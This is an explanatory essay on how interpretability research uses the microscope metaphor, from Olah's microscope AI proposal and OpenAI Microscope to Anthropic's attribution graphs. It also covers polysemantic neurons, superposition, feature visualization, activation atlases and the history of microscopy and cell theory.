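# The microscope metaphor in neural network interpretability, from neuron atlases to attribution graphs

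## Three uses of the word microscope, and the terms they need

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network in terms people can understand. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers using example data, so the people who build a network usually do not know how it arrives at its results. Researchers in this field have called three different things a microscope.

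Microscope AI is a proposal to train a network to predict data, examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and never run it as an agent. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, published on 1 November 2019, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI.

OpenAI Microscope is a public website that OpenAI released in April 2020. Its pictures show what kind of image each neuron responds to in several widely studied vision networks.

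*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published by Anthropic on 27 March 2025, uses the phrase "AI microscope" for a method that traces how a language model reaches a particular answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others, and by how much, while the model processed one prompt.

The three uses have people in common. Olah and Shan Carter both worked on OpenAI Microscope and later on Anthropic's method. In a comment under evhub's post, Olah called the post "pretty accurate" and said that the thinking of Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI. He credited Nick Cammarata, a colleague at OpenAI, with coining the term.

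### The network as specimen and the network as lens

An observer looks through a microscope's lens to learn about a specimen. In OpenAI Microscope and in Anthropic's method, the specimen is the network. OpenAI calls its vision networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in great detail. Microscope AI instead uses the network as the lens, and the specimen is the world that the network's training data describe.

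*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates this second arrangement with Google Translate. People ordinarily use it for its output, the translated sentence. A microscope in Olah's sense would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system learned in training, and its user would learn about languages without asking for a translation.

| | Specimen | Lens | Observer | What is seen | What it is for |
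|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI (November 2019) | The world, as far as the training data describe it | A trained predictive network, together with the tools for reading it | A person, or an automated process, that decides what to do | Regularities that the network has learned from the data | Gaining knowledge to act on without building an agent |
| OpenAI Microscope (April 2020) | A vision network | Techniques that turn neurons into pictures | Anyone with a web browser | What makes each neuron respond | Exploring neurons, and checking and sharing claims about them |
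| Anthropic's AI microscope (March 2025) | A language model at work on one prompt | A more readable substitute for the model, and the graph drawn from it | Interpretability researchers | The internal steps that lead to one next word | Finding out how the model reaches its answers and whether it does what its developers intend |

The lens entry for microscope AI has two parts because a trained network, unlike a piece of glass, is not transparent. Somebody has to understand the network before seeing anything through it, so microscope AI depends on the kind of tools the other two projects supply. Olah had made this connection in an earlier essay, *Visualizing Representations*, where he compared a neural network to a telescope. An astronomer learns something about the telescope by watching how it magnifies the sky, but the remarkable part is what the astronomer learns about the stars. He then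 argued that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on.

Knowing what a network has learned is still different from knowing about the world. If a network has learned a false regularity from its data, a researcher can identify that regularity correctly but form a false belief by assuming it holds in the world.

### The parts of a car detector

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a vision network that sorts photographs into categories, including many dog breeds. Most of the standard examples in this field come from it.

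A neuron, or unit, is one number computed inside a network, which is high for some inputs and low for others. Its value on a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the network computes each layer from the results of earlier ones. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the layers of InceptionV1 build up gradually from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

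The network has a car detector in one of its middle layers, written 4c:447 because it is unit 447 of layer 4c. OpenAI says its website should help people check claims such as that this detector draws on a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) in the previous layer. Each of those two detectors is connected to the car detector by a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation affects another's. A positive weight raises the later neuron's activation, and a negative weight lowers it.

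The arithmetic is short. The network multiplies each earlier activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. With invented numbers, the car detector might compute:

car = max(0, 0.5 × wheel + 0.4 × window − 1)

For a photograph of a car, with wheel at 3 and window at 2, the car detector gives 1.3. For a bicycle, with wheel at 3 and window at 0, it gives 0.5. A photograph with neither gives a total of −1, which becomes 0. The real detector has many more inputs, and its weights also depend on position within the patch of image it covers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading networks neuron by neuron, reports that wheels excite the detector at the bottom of the patch and windows excite it at the top. The network repeats the detector, with the same weights, at every place in the image, and "neuron" here usually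 means the whole set of copies.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. It may be represented by one neuron or by a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons such as "0.6 of this neuron plus 0.8 of that one". In *Feature Visualization* (2017), adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics gives a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic. Researchers do not fully agree on the definition of a feature. Olah and colleagues define it as any function that assigns one number to an input, and treat it as a separate claim that most such features in a network are meaningful. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes meaning part of the definition by requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect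 on what the model does with it.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. The wheel, window and car detectors form a small circuit with the weights that join them. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. To test their understanding of another circuit, which detects curves, they set all the weights by hand according to their theory, and the result behaved much like the trained original. They also admit that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original.

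### Polysemantic neurons

The car detector is an easy case, since one neuron stands for one thing. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 is harder because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* had already shown this unit in 2017, with pictures of cats, foxes and cars, and took such cases as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

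Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron responds to both cats and cars, not to a feature they share, such as two round shiny objects side by side. When they had a computer construct images that strongly excite the neuron, the images clearly showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues require more evidence than pictures: changing the neuron's activation must also change the model's behaviour on both concepts. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that neurons with unrelated responses begin to appear in layer 4d of InceptionV1. Newer vision networks such as DINOv2 have them too. The running example in *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The different meanings tend to reach such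 a unit from different neurons in the previous layer, so *DUNE* sorts the incoming connections accordingly and splits the unit into subunits that add up exactly to the original.

A polysemantic neuron is hard to interpret because its activation is ambiguous and its connections are even more so. A high activation of 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that cat faces matter there, or car fronts, or both. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider these individually.

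### Superposition

The network has a clean car detector in layer 4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this spreading of features over shared neurons superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. They argue that mixed neurons might be unavoidable if dogs and cars were hard to tell apart, but here the network has already separated cars from everything else before it mixes them with dogs.

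Their explanation is that a network can store far more features if the directions representing them overlap slightly. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

The price is what Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call interference. Write the layer's activations as a sum of directions of length one, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Reading the dog feature along its own direction then gives:

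dog reading = dog + overlap × car

Let the overlap be 0.2, again an invented figure. A photograph with a car of strength 5 and no dog then gives a false dog reading of 1. The next layer can remove this error by subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero, but a real dog of strength 5 in a photograph without cars then reads as 4. If two features that each overlap with dogs by 0.2 are both present at strength 5, the false reading rises to 2, and subtracting 1 no longer removes it. So the scheme works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Cars and dogs fit this condition well enough, since few photographs show both.

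Experiments with very small networks support this. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons went from representing one feature to representing several as the features became sparser. In one series with ten features, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons once each feature was present in no more than about 4 per cent of inputs, so no neuron represented only one feature any more.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose the directions of two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions don't overlap and each feature can be recovered perfectly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have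 its own, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found direct evidence that some of the network's features can't be seen by examining one neuron at a time. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. This revealed features that had been missed and separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. The same difficulty arises with the car feature in the layer after 4c. Someone who examines that layer neuron by neuron will find dog detectors with an odd secondary response to cars, and may never notice that the layer represents cars.

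### How a language model produces the next word

Anthropic's method examines a language model, which continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model first splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at "is" can come to depend on "Dallas". A block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the numbers at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing list, so the list after any layer is the original plus everything attention and the MLPs have added so far.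 After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities. It selects a token, often the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

The neurons in the MLPs are typically polysemantic, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the mismatch between neurons and meaningful concepts as a major obstacle, especially in language models. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a substitute for the MLPs that computes nearly the same results using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label each one by reading passages of text on which it is active, much as a visitor to OpenAI Microscope judges a neuron by its pictures. Unlike those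 neurons, which are part of the model being studied (the specimen), transcoder features are part of the substitute used to study it (the lens). Lindsey and colleagues so treat what the features show as hypotheses about the model, which they test by intervening in the model itself.

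## How neural network research came to compare itself with microscopy

Olah made his telescope comparison in *Visualizing Representations* (2015), several years before he compared the study of neural networks with microscopy. The essay is about two-dimensional maps of what a network computes. To draw such a map, a researcher records the activations of one layer for many inputs. Each input's activations are a list of numbers, which the researcher treats as a point in a space with many dimensions. A program then flattens this space onto a page, keeping inputs with similar activations close together as far as possible.

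Olah gave examples of discoveries about both the telescope (the network) and the stars (the data). The telescope example was a map of English sentences inside a network that translated them into French. Olah was surprised that the sentences were grouped mainly by their first word. For the stars, he used a map of a random sample of English Wikipedia articles, a large part of which belonged to sports. He had not expected this, and he explained it by the many separate articles on athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons. He was not sure this map was very useful.

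It is sometimes hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the text or from the network. Some networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gives a direction. Olah found words such as "boss" and "manager" at the masculine end of this direction, and "nurse" and "actress" at the feminine end. He thought this reflected the culture that produced the text, but added that the result depends on which text the network learned from and how well it learned. A single map isn't enough to tell which is the source. Olah noted that a scratch on a telescope's lens is easy to see, and that a poor telescope's flaws stand out beside a better one. But a smooth distortion would go unnoticed without a better telescope for comparison.

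He thought using networks to study data was as important as studying the networks themselves, and almost entirely unexplored. He also explained that microscopes and telescopes are easy cases because they produce ordinary visual scenes at a different scale, which human vision already handles well. Most other data loses nearly all its structure when forced into a picture. A microscope for neural networks therefore has to translate what it magnifies into a form people can understand.

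### Interfaces to what a model has learned

Olah said that Michael Nielsen had strongly influenced his essay. Nielsen and Shan Carter later developed the idea of learning through a model in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They wanted interfaces that let people work directly with a model's internal representations and so learn new ways of thinking.

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. The model behind it learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a character with 40 numbers, from which it can draw all 4,096 pixels. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the 40 numbers over a set of bold fonts, does the same for a set of ordinary fonts, and adds some of the difference to the font in question:

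bolder font = font + strength × (average bold font − average ordinary font)

The result is better than simply thickening every stroke, which soon fills in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. The tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the space open and the letter legible. The model learned this rule from the fonts, many of whose designers follow it.

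Carter and Nielsen distinguished two ways to use a computer. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks it for an answer. In cognitive transformation, the person adopts the computer's operations and representations as part of their own thinking, as an experienced Photoshop user does. Their hope, similar to the one behind microscope AI, was that a sufficiently powerful model might contain ideas no human had discovered. They wondered whether someone exploring a model of paintings made before cubism could find cubism in it.

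The font tool falls well short of that. Professional designers already knew the rule about enclosed space, and the model contained it only implicitly. Carter and Nielsen wanted future interfaces to present such principles explicitly, but admitted that this was a long way off. They also described some face models that had learned something false. Adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

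### The argument of *Zoom In*

Carter and Nielsen described their interfaces as a kind of cartography. Olah and colleagues made the microscope the central comparison in *Zoom In*, published in March 2020. Olah had presented the ideas in a keynote talk the year before.

Olah and colleagues begin their argument with the history of science. Microscopes let people see cells, which led to cellular biology. X-ray crystallography, which works out the structure of molecules from the way they scatter X-rays, helped reveal the structure of DNA and led to molecular biology. Cellular biology studies different objects from zoology and is a different kind of inquiry, so these instruments did more than add precision. Pictures of neurons had begun to reveal a similarly rich world inside neural networks, and Olah and colleagues asked whether deep learning might be at a comparable, though more modest, turning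 point. Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour, but they proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" finally answers the complaint that such work is too qualitative to be scientific by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and it changed the world. The paper also gives a practical reason to begin with small parts. Researchers had no agreed way to judge interpretability work, and true statements about a whole network are hard to make, but a claim about a few neurons and weights can be shown false.

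The historical part of this argument uses only instruments that succeeded. These examples show that a new instrument can give rise to a science, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The defence of qualitative work is limited in a similar way, because qualitative results can include pictures of things that don't exist.

Olah and colleagues were open about the risk of being wrong. They modelled their programme on three claims about cells that biology texts attribute to the German physiologist Theodor Schwann, writing in 1839:

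1. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things.
2. The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
3. Cells form freely, much as crystals do.

Biologists still accept versions of the first two. The third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out false, and made three of their own, which they called speculative:

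1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The evidence for these claims was strongest for individual features such as the curve detectors of InceptionV1, for which Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments. Images optimized to excite these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that excited them most, and the neurons responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. The weights leading into the detectors could be read as a procedure for finding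 curves, and the later neurons that used the detectors responded to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. The seventh argument was the set of handmade weights described earlier. Even so, the researchers could not rule out that something else occasionally excites these neurons.

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors and one other simple kind of detector had turned up in several vision networks, including some with different designs or training data. To show why universality mattered, they imagined a world in which every species had cells with entirely different parts. Biologists there might give up studying cells in general and concentrate on a few important species. If universality were mostly false, interpretability researchers would also have to concentrate on a few important models, and hope that these stopped changing every year.

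### Microscopes before and after *Micrographia*

Olah and colleagues wrote that microscopes seem to have languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* (1665), a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. That figure is reasonable, though nobody knows for certain who built the first microscope. The Huntington library's guide to the book places the invention about fifty years before Hooke began his observations. *From Animaculum to single molecules* credits Hans and Zacharias Janssen with a microscope around 1590, which would make the gap about 75 years.

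According to *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*, Galileo built a microscope in the mid-1620s, and Federico Cesi and Francesco Stelluti used it to examine a bee and a beetle. Hooke was not the first to publish microscopic observations, but the Huntington credits him with popularizing the microscope for the systematic study of nature. The first printing of his book, 2,800 copies, sold out within two years, according to *Quantitative biology of single neurons*.

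The claim that *Micrographia* was the turning point is harder to defend. In a lecture dated February 1692, Hooke himself complained that the microscope had become "almost out of Use and Repute". In extracts on the Lens on Leeuwenhoek web page *Hooke*, he explained that most of the people who had promoted such research were gone, and that their successors believed its subjects were exhausted and it would bring no profit. He named only one serious user, Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch microscopist who discovered microorganisms. Hooke was Leeuwenhoek's main supporter at the Royal Society and had opponents there, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account fits the historian Marian Fournier's count, given on another page of the site, in which Leeuwenhoek alone produced about three-quarters of all microscopical work between 1685 and his death in 1723.

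Ratcliff (2009), in *The quest for the invisible*, rejects the traditional account that the microscope became a toy for most of the eighteenth century. His evidence is a bibliography of 2,900 titles, many of which earlier historians had not known. He argues that scholars kept their microscopes but stopped making observations that nobody else could repeat. For some decades they preferred to study small but visible things such as seeds and insects, then began returning to invisible organisms in the 1740s.

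In Ratcliff's account, the difficulty was partly social. Only one person at a time could look through a microscope, and craftsmen made each instrument individually, so two observers could not be sure of seeing the same thing. Some authors described their procedures fully enough for others to repeat them, but some kept them secret, as Leeuwenhoek did with his best methods. *The unseen world* suggests that Leeuwenhoek's contemporaries might have dismissed him as a charlatan if Hooke had not repeated his observations, demonstrated them to the Royal Society and published the method.

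This history partly supports Olah and colleagues, because qualitative drawings did start a new field of study. It gives less support to the idea that a striking book is enough, because the observations that lasted were those that other people could repeat.

### Lens errors and distrust of images

Early lenses distorted what people saw. In spherical aberration, light passing through the edge of a lens focuses at a different place from light passing near its centre, so a point looks blurred. In chromatic aberration, different colours focus at different places, which produces coloured fringes. These errors were worse in compound microscopes, which have two or more lenses, than in Leeuwenhoek's single-lens microscopes.

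In the chapter "Microscopes" of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking says the errors were serious enough to explain why many scientists avoided microscopes. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, a French anatomist and a founder of the study of tissues, would not allow one in his laboratory. He wrote that people who observe in obscurity each see in their own way. Hacking thinks the ban was sensible, because microscopes then showed mainly the effects of their own optics.

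Others have found the old instruments better than their reputation. In *The Body through the Lens*, Foland (2014) repeated eighteenth-century observations with museum microscopes and concluded that aberration had not limited the instruments' usefulness. Some could even show bacteria. Ball reports in *Early Microscopes Offered Sharp Vision* that the microscopist Brian Ford has likewise argued that the first microscopes gave clearer images than people usually suppose.

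Foland's cases suggest that misinterpretation caused at least as much trouble as poor optics. What he saw through the old lenses often differed from the printed illustrations, and he attributes this partly to the observers' expectations. The naturalist Buffon, for example, claimed to have watched conception under his microscope. Stronger lenses did not guarantee a correct interpretation. Giovanni Della Torre, a physician in Naples, concluded that blood corpuscles were spheres. William Hewson corrected him in the 1770s, describing them as concave discs after using the same type of microscope with weaker lenses.

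Even a correct observation could have little effect. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits reported tiny organisms associated with plague, but doctors had no theory of germs, so his report did not change how they treated the disease.

Some errors did come from the instrument. In the early nineteenth century, many researchers believed that all living matter consisted of small globules of equal size. Wilk's *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis* notes that some historians attribute this belief to lens aberration. According to Hacking, certain globules were not real, but scientists were still debating their existence in the 1860s. Joseph Jackson Lister had already shown the Royal Society in 1830 how to combine lenses to remove most spherical and chromatic error at high magnification, as *J J Lister and the establishment of histology* recounts. Science Museum Group's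 *Achromatic Microscope made for J J Lister* credits his lens with encouraging scientists to accept the microscope as a reliable tool for medical research.

### The slow path to cell theory

In *Micrographia*, Hooke used the word "cells" for the pores he saw in a thin slice of cork. Schwann published his cell theory 174 years later. If the microscope is a precedent for the work in *Zoom In*, a general theory would probably come long after the first pictures.

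The theory began with plants in 1838, when the botanist Matthias Schleiden described the nucleus and wall as characteristic parts of plant cells. Schwann extended the idea to animals a year later. In their account, which *Once upon a time the cell membranes* describes, cells formed from a shapeless substance they called cytoblastema. Part of it supposedly clotted into a small body, the nucleolus, which attracted more material until a nucleus and then a whole cell had grown around it. Schleiden thought this always happened inside existing cells, while Schwann believed it could also happen outside them.

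*Virchow's Pathological Views*, a nineteenth-century article, describes how other researchers corrected the mistake by looking again. In 1844 the botanist Hugo von Mohl reported that the nucleus appears before the nucleolus, and that new plant cells arise only inside existing ones. In 1852 Robert Remak rejected free formation altogether, and the pathologist Rudolf Virchow made it a central principle of his work that every cell comes from another cell. The error had lasted about thirteen years, even though researchers were studying cells under microscopes.

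Schwann carefully separated his results from his speculation. *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends* notes that he used "cell theory" for the principle that all parts of plants and animals develop from cells. He put his thoughts about its consequences, including the idea that each cell has a life of its own, in a final part with a different name. The three claims in *Zoom In* do not keep results and speculation separate in this way.

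The cell theory took even longer to be accepted. In 1948 the Oxford cytologist John Baker began a review of its history and evidence because several zoology textbooks of the previous two decades had cast doubt on it (Maienschein, 2023). The historian Dröscher (2026) still disputes the popular comparison of cells with atoms. The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, is open to a similar dispute, since features could exist and be useful to study without being fundamental.

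### Hacking's two tests

In 1981 Hacking published "Do We See Through a Microscope?". Franklin (1993) explains in *Experimental Questions* that the question was really how scientists come to believe a result from a complicated instrument and how they distinguish it from something the instrument created. Hacking developed his answer in the 1983 chapter.

Hacking thinks that people's trust in microscopes depends only a little on having a theory of how they work. Few biologists know much optics, and people rightly believed much of what they saw before the physicist Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how a microscope forms an image. People went on trusting the images after his theory replaced the old one.

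Biologists trust what they see through a microscope partly because they can act on the specimen. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell with a fine glass needle can watch the needle pierce the cell wall and the fluid spread. If the cell responds as expected, it becomes hard to believe that the cell is an illusion produced by the lens.

It also comes from agreement between different instruments. Hacking's example is a set of small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots might have been artefacts, produced by the instrument or by the way the specimen was prepared. To find out, his colleague Richard Skaer placed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot under both microscopes. He photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the specimen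 gives off. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes. The two instruments rely on almost entirely unrelated physics, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

These two sources of trust can serve as tests for any instrument, including those that researchers use on neural networks:

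- Intervention: researchers predict what will happen if they change the structure they claim to see, then change it and check the prediction.
- Independent agreement: researchers examine the same specimen with methods that work on different principles, and check whether each shows the same structure in the same place.

Intervening on a network means changing an activation or a weight. In the simplified car detector described earlier, setting the wheel weight to zero should lower the response to the car photograph from 1.3 to 0. If a real detector kept responding after the corresponding change, the account of its circuit would be wrong or incomplete. Researchers can make such changes exactly and repeat them as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a cell. But interventions can also mislead. Hacking notes that most of the dyes that make cells visible are poisons, so the observer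 often sees a dead and damaged cell. Similarly, a researcher can force a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

Agreement between independent methods is harder to obtain, because two pictures of one neuron made by the same optimization procedure may share the same flaw. The case for curve detectors is stronger because Olah and colleagues examined the weights as well as the neurons' responses to images. The weights would show a procedure for finding curves even if the pictures were misleading.

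Neither test gives certainty, and Franklin notes that scientists sometimes have only one kind of instrument or no way to intervene. They then need other checks, such as calibration, which tests whether the instrument reproduces a known result. Franklin's example is the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo's search for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. Morpurgo's apparatus at first measured charges of every size, though physicists knew that almost all charges are whole multiples of the electron's. They had reason to trust its failure to find fractional charges only after he had adjusted it and it measured whole multiples.

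The lettered grid allowed a similar check. Its makers drew it large, shrank it photographically and then saw the same letters through every kind of microscope. Interpretability researchers can similarly build a small network with a known circuit and check whether their method finds it. Success would show that the method works on that network, but it may still miss or distort structures in a large trained network.

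## How pictures of neurons and layers are made

The pictures that Olah and colleagues compared with the first drawings of cells come from feature visualization. A researcher chooses a neuron in a trained network, and a program creates an image to make that neuron respond as strongly as possible. The program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step until a pattern appears, perhaps fur, an eye or a wheel.

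### Optimizing an image

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and changes the image. At each step the program calculates the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the neuron's activation would rise or fall if that pixel became brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

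new image = old image + step size × gradient

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.5, and a neuron computes 2 × first pixel − second pixel. Its activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel becomes 0.7 and the second 0.4, and the activation rises to 1. In a real network the gradient depends on the current image, so the program recalculates it after every step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that this process usually leads to a local maximum, an image where no small change raises the activation. A very different image might activate the neuron more.

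The same procedure can target a direction, a whole layer or one of the classes the network sorts images into. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert got better pictures of a class by maximizing its logit, the raw score the network gives it, than by maximizing its probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

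On its own, the procedure produces mostly noise. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron but do not occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones appear to be part of the cause, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand the effect.

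Researchers therefore restrict the search, which they call regularization. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the quantity the program maximizes:

activation of the neuron − strength × roughness of the image

Roughness can be measured as the total difference between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it suppresses noise but also sharp edges, which many neurons detect.

With transformation robustness, the program shifts, rotates and resizes the image by small random amounts before each step, so the image has to excite the neuron in many slightly different positions. These changes disrupt noise patterns that depend on the exact alignment of pixels but leave shapes such as an eye recognizable. For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5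 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The program also described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusted those instead of the pixels. It scaled the waves so that fine detail no longer dominated each step, and it separated colours that usually vary together in photographs. The pictures looked much better, although in principle these changes affect only the route to a maximum and not where the maxima are.

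A stronger restriction uses a second network, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. This produces the pictures that look most like photographs, but a viewer can no longer tell which parts reflect the neuron and which come from the second network. With any method, too little restriction produces noise, and too much produces a picture of what photographs usually look like, whether or not the neuron responds to it.

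A single picture can also show just one of the things that excite a neuron. The ordinary picture of unit 4a:143 in InceptionV1 has eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, with a reward for making them different. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details into the pictures.

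### Dataset examples and tuning curves

One way to see what a neuron responds to is to collect dataset examples. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network and looks at the ones that activate the neuron most. These show how the neuron behaves on real images, and the researcher can also look at photographs that activate it only moderately. But dataset examples do not separate what causes the neuron to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a set of dog photographs cannot easily show whether a neuron responds to the eyes or to the whole face.

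Feature visualization is meant to solve this problem. Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation. This holds for the artificial image, except for details that come from the regularization. It does not show that the same thing excites the neuron in ordinary photographs, or that nothing else does. The picture also shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, so a feature that produces 70 per cent of the maximum activation may never appear in it.

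Synthetic tuning curves, a method from neuroscience, give a researcher more control. The researcher draws a series of artificial images that differ in one respect, such as the angle of a line, and plots the neuron's activation against it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies this method to neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with artificial curves that varied in orientation, tightness and background, and found that the neurons responded only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. *Curve Detectors* treats such tests as the best evidence that these neurons ignore irrelevant changes in the image.

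A tuning curve tests only what the researcher thought to vary. It would have shown that unit 4e:55 responds to cars as well as cats only if someone had tried cars. The researcher also has to make the test images, which is easy for curves but laborious for dogs' heads, for which Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model. Dataset examples are better for finding wrong labels. The high-low frequency detectors often respond at the edge of an object, so they look like boundary detectors, but photographs showed that they also respond where the level of detail changes without a boundary.

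All three methods measure the activation of the same neuron, but they choose their images differently, so the results of one can be used to correct the others.

### The activation atlas

A picture of one neuron gives no overview of a layer, and neurons rarely act alone. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which say less about English than the words people make from them. Their activation atlas, published in March 2019, shows combinations of neurons that occur together in practice. They made it in five steps:

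1. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which the network was trained.
2. From each photograph they kept the activations of one layer at one random position, away from the edges. This gave a million lists of numbers, or vectors, each with perhaps 512 entries.
3. A program called UMAP arranged the vectors on a two-dimensional map of the kind Olah had used in *Visualizing Representations*.
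4. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.
5. They used feature visualization to make an image for each average.

For the last step they changed the quantity to maximize. Let *v* be the average vector and *h* the activations that the developing image produces. The usual choice is the dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, which becomes large if *h* points roughly the same way as *v* or if *h* is simply very long. Carter and colleagues used

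(h·v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖‖v‖)^n

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors. This equals the dot product multiplied *n* times by the cosine of the angle between them, so a larger *n* gives direction more weight. Take a *v* of length 1. One image produces an *h* of length 3 in exactly the same direction, and another produces an *h* of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees. The plain dot product favours the second image, 5 to 3. With *n* = 1 the scores are 2.5 and 3, and the image with the right combination of activations wins.

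They also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. For this they calculated the attribution of each vector to each class:

attribution = h · ∇logit

∇logit stands for the rates at which a class's score changes as each neuron's activation increases. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and the rates are 0.5 and −0.3, the attribution is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Each cell's label comes from the average attribution over that cell. The class scores are a linear function of the activations in the last layer. For earlier layers, the calculation approximates everything that follows as linear, and the labels can be somewhat chaotic.

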